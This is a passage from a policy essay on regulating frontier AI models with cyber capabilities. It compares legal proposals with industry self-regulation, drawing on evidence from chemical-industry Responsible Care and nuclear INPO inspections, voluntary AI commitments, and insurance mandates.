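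From December 2027, the Act will require some of the sharing that Akrites now arranges by contract. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the maintainer and, if it has written a fix, share the code. Glasswing's revised terms let members decide whether to pass on such findings, but members that sell software in the EU will no longer have that choice for the components they use.

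The Act does not cover volunteers who do not supply their software commercially, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. However, these exemptions do not fund the work of handling the extra reports that manufacturers will have to send to volunteer projects.

### Competing federal proposals

The United States has no comparable federal statute. The executive order of 2 June relies on voluntary cooperation, and companies and lawmakers disagree about what should follow it.

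On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Two of its terms probably explain why. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, which would make it easier for a developer to hire a lenient one. It would also let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials might be unable to prove that the risk was imminent even if they were convinced the model was dangerous.

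The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The wording matters because a federal law with weak duties and broad pre-emption could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed further requirements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Power over training would let officials act before a dangerous model existed, which neither the state laws nor the leaked draft would allow.

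David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often to keep out competitors. The waiting period is poor evidence of this, since it would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge fits the leaked draft better, because Anthropic already has to obey California's law and the draft would have replaced parts of the state rules with terms Anthropic wrote.

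### Functions that no law covers

No law in force determines which defenders get a restricted model first. The laws regulate the danger a model poses and leave the developer free to choose who benefits from it. This affected the European Union in the spring, when it was due to gain enforcement powers but had no access to Mythos. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that Europeans must have access to models with high cyber capabilities. But the AI Act gives the Commission access to a model only to evaluate it, and does not entitle a hospital, for example, to use it.

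The think tank CEPS (2026) argues that Europe needs no new law because the AI Act already covers most of the problem that Mythos raised. That is a fair view of the model's risks, but CEPS also wants defenders with less money to get early access, and the Act has no provision for that.

The law has similar gaps on repairing flaws. No AI or product-security law sets a deadline for outside finders to report flaws, requires them to merge duplicate reports, or makes companies that rely on open-source software pay its maintainers. Custom, contracts and donations fill these gaps for now. New York's law makes large AI developers share the cost of the office that oversees them. Legislators could adopt a similar charge to pay maintainers to handle the reports that the developers' models produce.

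## Evidence on whether self-regulation can replace regulation

In industry self-regulation, companies agree on rules for their own conduct and try to hold one another to them. Few defenders of the AI collaborations want them to replace law completely, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed mandatory testing. But voluntary arrangements already take the place of regulation on matters that no law covers, such as early access and paying maintainers. The chemical and nuclear industries have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

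### The case for leaving it to companies

The simplest argument for self-regulation is that it can take effect sooner than law. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview when the company announced Glasswing in April 2026, whereas the EU's general duty to fix software flaws starts in December 2027. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods and follow one approach in countries with different legal systems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge these advantages in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study otherwise critical of such measures.

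Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand the technology. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's expertise, partly because companies pay more. It wanted the industry to inspect itself as well, but warned that this could not substitute for government oversight.

Government action can also be clumsy. The June export order took a model away from both defenders and attackers. But CNAS responded by proposing a better government process rather than less regulation.

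*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that insurers could control catastrophic AI risks, possibly more effectively than public institutions can now. But its plan relies on a law that makes developers buy the insurance.

### The free-rider problem

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how frontier AI developers could free-ride on safety, benefiting from each other's efforts without contributing. One developer's carelessness could turn the public against the whole industry, so its competitors would bear much of the harm. That gives each developer a reason to spend too little on safety.

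Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster caused by any one of six developers would cost each of them $10 billion. One developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. On average, this would save the group $3 billion, but the developer would save only $500 million of that. It will skip the precaution unless it expects to lose at least $500 million in penalties for skipping it. If the others would catch it only one time in ten, the penalty must be at least $5 billion, which is closer to the loss of a market than to a fine.

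Real associations rarely have such penalties, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also discusses two related problems that make membership a poor guide to conduct. One is adverse selection, in which the worst performers join because membership makes them look respectable. The other is moral hazard, in which members make less effort after joining because outsiders cannot see what they do.

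Wang and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in voluntary AI measures. A company can decline to take part, keep only some of its promises, or act in ways nobody can verify, all without penalty.

### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

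The codes required certain procedures but let companies choose their own targets, and each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any members for breaking the codes when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

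King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility on how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

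Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only at companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress it would probably have made anyway.

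Later research strengthened the finding on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the gap equalled between three and four years of reductions.

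The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion wrecks their own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

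From 2005 the American Chemistry Council required members of its Responsible Care programme to get outside certification, which should have addressed the lack of independent checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. This may be because a certifier can confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether it pollutes less. AI companies that have promised outside audits could repeat this mistake if their standards cover procedures rather than results.

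### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 persuaded US nuclear operators that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission's 2011 report describes its inspections:

1. INPO assembles about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection.
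2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and takes up to two more to write and review its report.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. The plant must document how it will correct any problems.
4. At an annual conference, INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot.

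The system is still much the same. INPO visits plants about every two years and has a budget of roughly $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the section INPO wrote for the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). It now also monitors plants between visits and sends larger teams to those that perform badly.

Peer pressure works in the private meetings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because the executives applying it understand the business and would suffer from an accident at a colleague's plant. Around 40% of plants received the top grade, so an executive whose plant received a low grade of 4 could not plausibly claim the standard was too high. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the operators of the best plants.

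Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less for those with good grades. It requires members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no utility had tried to do without INPO. Insurance alone had not been enough, since operators already had liability cover from another insurer before Three Mile Island. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, handles shared risks better because its members pay for one another's accidents and so have a direct reason to prevent them.

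The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, stands behind both. The case that established INPO's authority began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The NRC's power to stop the plant complemented INPO's expertise.

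US nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to measure how much INPO contributed. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, which King and Lenox could do for the chemical industry. The government also tightened regulation after 1979, which may explain some of the improvement.

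The National Commission gives an example of self-policing without firm government control. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market.

Even the nuclear model may be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have no operating plant yet, so they have less to lose from exclusion than an established utility. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often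 and justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could undermine the industry's self-regulation, which works well partly because of the regulator.

### Sharing information about attacks

Since 1998 the US government has encouraged information-sharing centres in which companies in the same sector, such as banks or utilities, pool reports of cyberattacks. These centres resemble the Frontier Model Forum more closely than INPO does, because they mainly exchange warnings.

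Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled how companies would behave in a centre for sharing security information. Sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money. But each company does best by reading the others' reports and withholding its own, so the exchange breaks down unless members have another incentive to contribute. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and the benefits are greater in more competitive industries.

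Neither model measures whether real centres have prevented attacks, but both suggest that the important figures are how many members contribute and how much, which the Forum's updates omit.

### How AI companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety.

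Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company one point for each question where its documents supported a yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

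These scores measure published evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also get zero. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so that promise fits them poorly. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of bad security and better evidence that the public could not check a promise made to the White House. The commitments included no system for monitoring them.

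The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six best scores. The Forum may help its members keep their commitments, but they are also among the largest developers and were among the first to sign, so they may have behaved the same way without it. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed any company's conduct.

Wang and colleagues recommended more specific promises tailored to each kind of company, such as a public progress report after six months. The companies' newer commitments to the White House partly follow this recommendation by including outside audits, but it is too early to score them.

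### Four conditions for self-regulation

The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, often the threat of government regulation, and have someone impartial check compliance. Together with the chemical and nuclear cases, this suggests four conditions for self-regulation to work. Members must share the losses when one of them fails, others must be able to observe how each member behaves, expulsion must be worse for a member than compliance, and a public authority must be ready to act if the industry does not. Nuclear operators met all four. Chemical companies shared a damaged reputation, but during the 1990s their programme had little independent checking and had never carried out its threat to expel members.

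Control over access to AI models comes closest to the nuclear example. Developers partly share losses, since OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic. Outside testers can examine a model's safeguards, but they cannot see whom a developer has turned away. The government has shown that it can take a careless developer's model off the market. Expulsion is the missing condition, because Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programmes and can expel only their users. Government pressure also gives developers almost no reason to grant access to organisations such as rural hospitals, although it does give them a reason to keep attackers out.

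AI companies do not share the losses from one company's unfavorable disclosures. If Anthropic's repair figures look bad, OpenAI may even gain customers. Publishing its ledger also led to an audit of Anthropic that a company publishing nothing would have avoided, so a cautious company might decide to publish less. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also keeps its grades from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, and INPO tells it about serious problems. No regulator has comparable information about what Glasswing's members find and fix.

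The software industry already has an unusual penalty for failing to fix a flaw, because the finder can publish it once the disclosure deadline passes. Users share the losses from an unfixed flaw, and anyone can see whether an open-source project has released a patch. The threat of publication puts real pressure on a company that would rather use its engineers elsewhere, but much less on a volunteer who has no spare time to write a patch. Expulsion from Akrites could serve as a penalty for its members, who would lose their say in which flaws it handles first, but most maintainers are not members. EU law will enforce the duty to repair from 2027, but only for manufacturers.

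Funding for open-source security meets the fewest conditions for effective self-regulation. Nobody can bar a company from using free software, and a company that gives nothing has little reason to feel embarrassed when thousands of others also give nothing. INPO avoids this problem because it bases dues on how many sites and reactors a utility has, and a utility that left would put its insurance at risk. Its annual budget is about seven times the cash that AI companies appear to have announced for open-source security in 2026. Open-source foundations have no similar way to pressure the companies that use their software, so getting all of them to contribute dependably would probably require a tax or a compulsory levy.

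### A developer that stays outside

The threat of expulsion does not deter a company that never joined. Even a well-meaning company could release a dangerous model. Trout points to the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning actors decide separately whether to do something risky, and the most optimistic actor's decision determines the outcome for everyone. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40%. A voluntary body can reduce that chance by sharing test results, but only among developers that act on them.

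The law has the most power over a domestic company that keeps its model on its own servers. Officials can order it to restrict the model, as they did with Anthropic, and customers lose access immediately. A statute could make such orders more predictable by requiring an outside test before release and giving the developer a way to appeal.

Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. An insurer would inspect each developer and could refuse cover, so developers could no longer escape the industry's standards by staying out of its own bodies. Insurers do not play this role today. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the worst things an AI-assisted cyberattack could cause.

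An insurance mandate would also have limits. Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that themselves, but a start-up might go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing, so insurance would do most to protect the victims of smaller developers. Claimants would also still have to show that the developer was liable for an attack carried out by a customer.

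Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to regulate because the release cannot be undone. The law can require tests or a delay before release and punish developers that skip them. After release, a recall order could make companies stop hosting the model, but it would not delete the copies attackers already have. Safety classifiers also offer little protection by then, since anyone running the model on their own computers can leave them out. The US testing framework reportedly excludes open models, so it does not test them even before release.

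The industry and the law may both be unable to constrain a foreign developer of open models. The EU can act if a company supplies its model on the European market, and the United States can stop domestic companies from offering the model. Neither measure would stop a criminal abroad from downloading the weights. An international agreement could help if the developer's government enforced it, but no group of companies can provide that enforcement.

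Defenders' main protection against such a developer is the head start of about six months before open models catch up, and patching has been too slow to make full use of it. A law could fund the people who write patches and require manufacturers to deliver them sooner, though it could not lengthen the head start.
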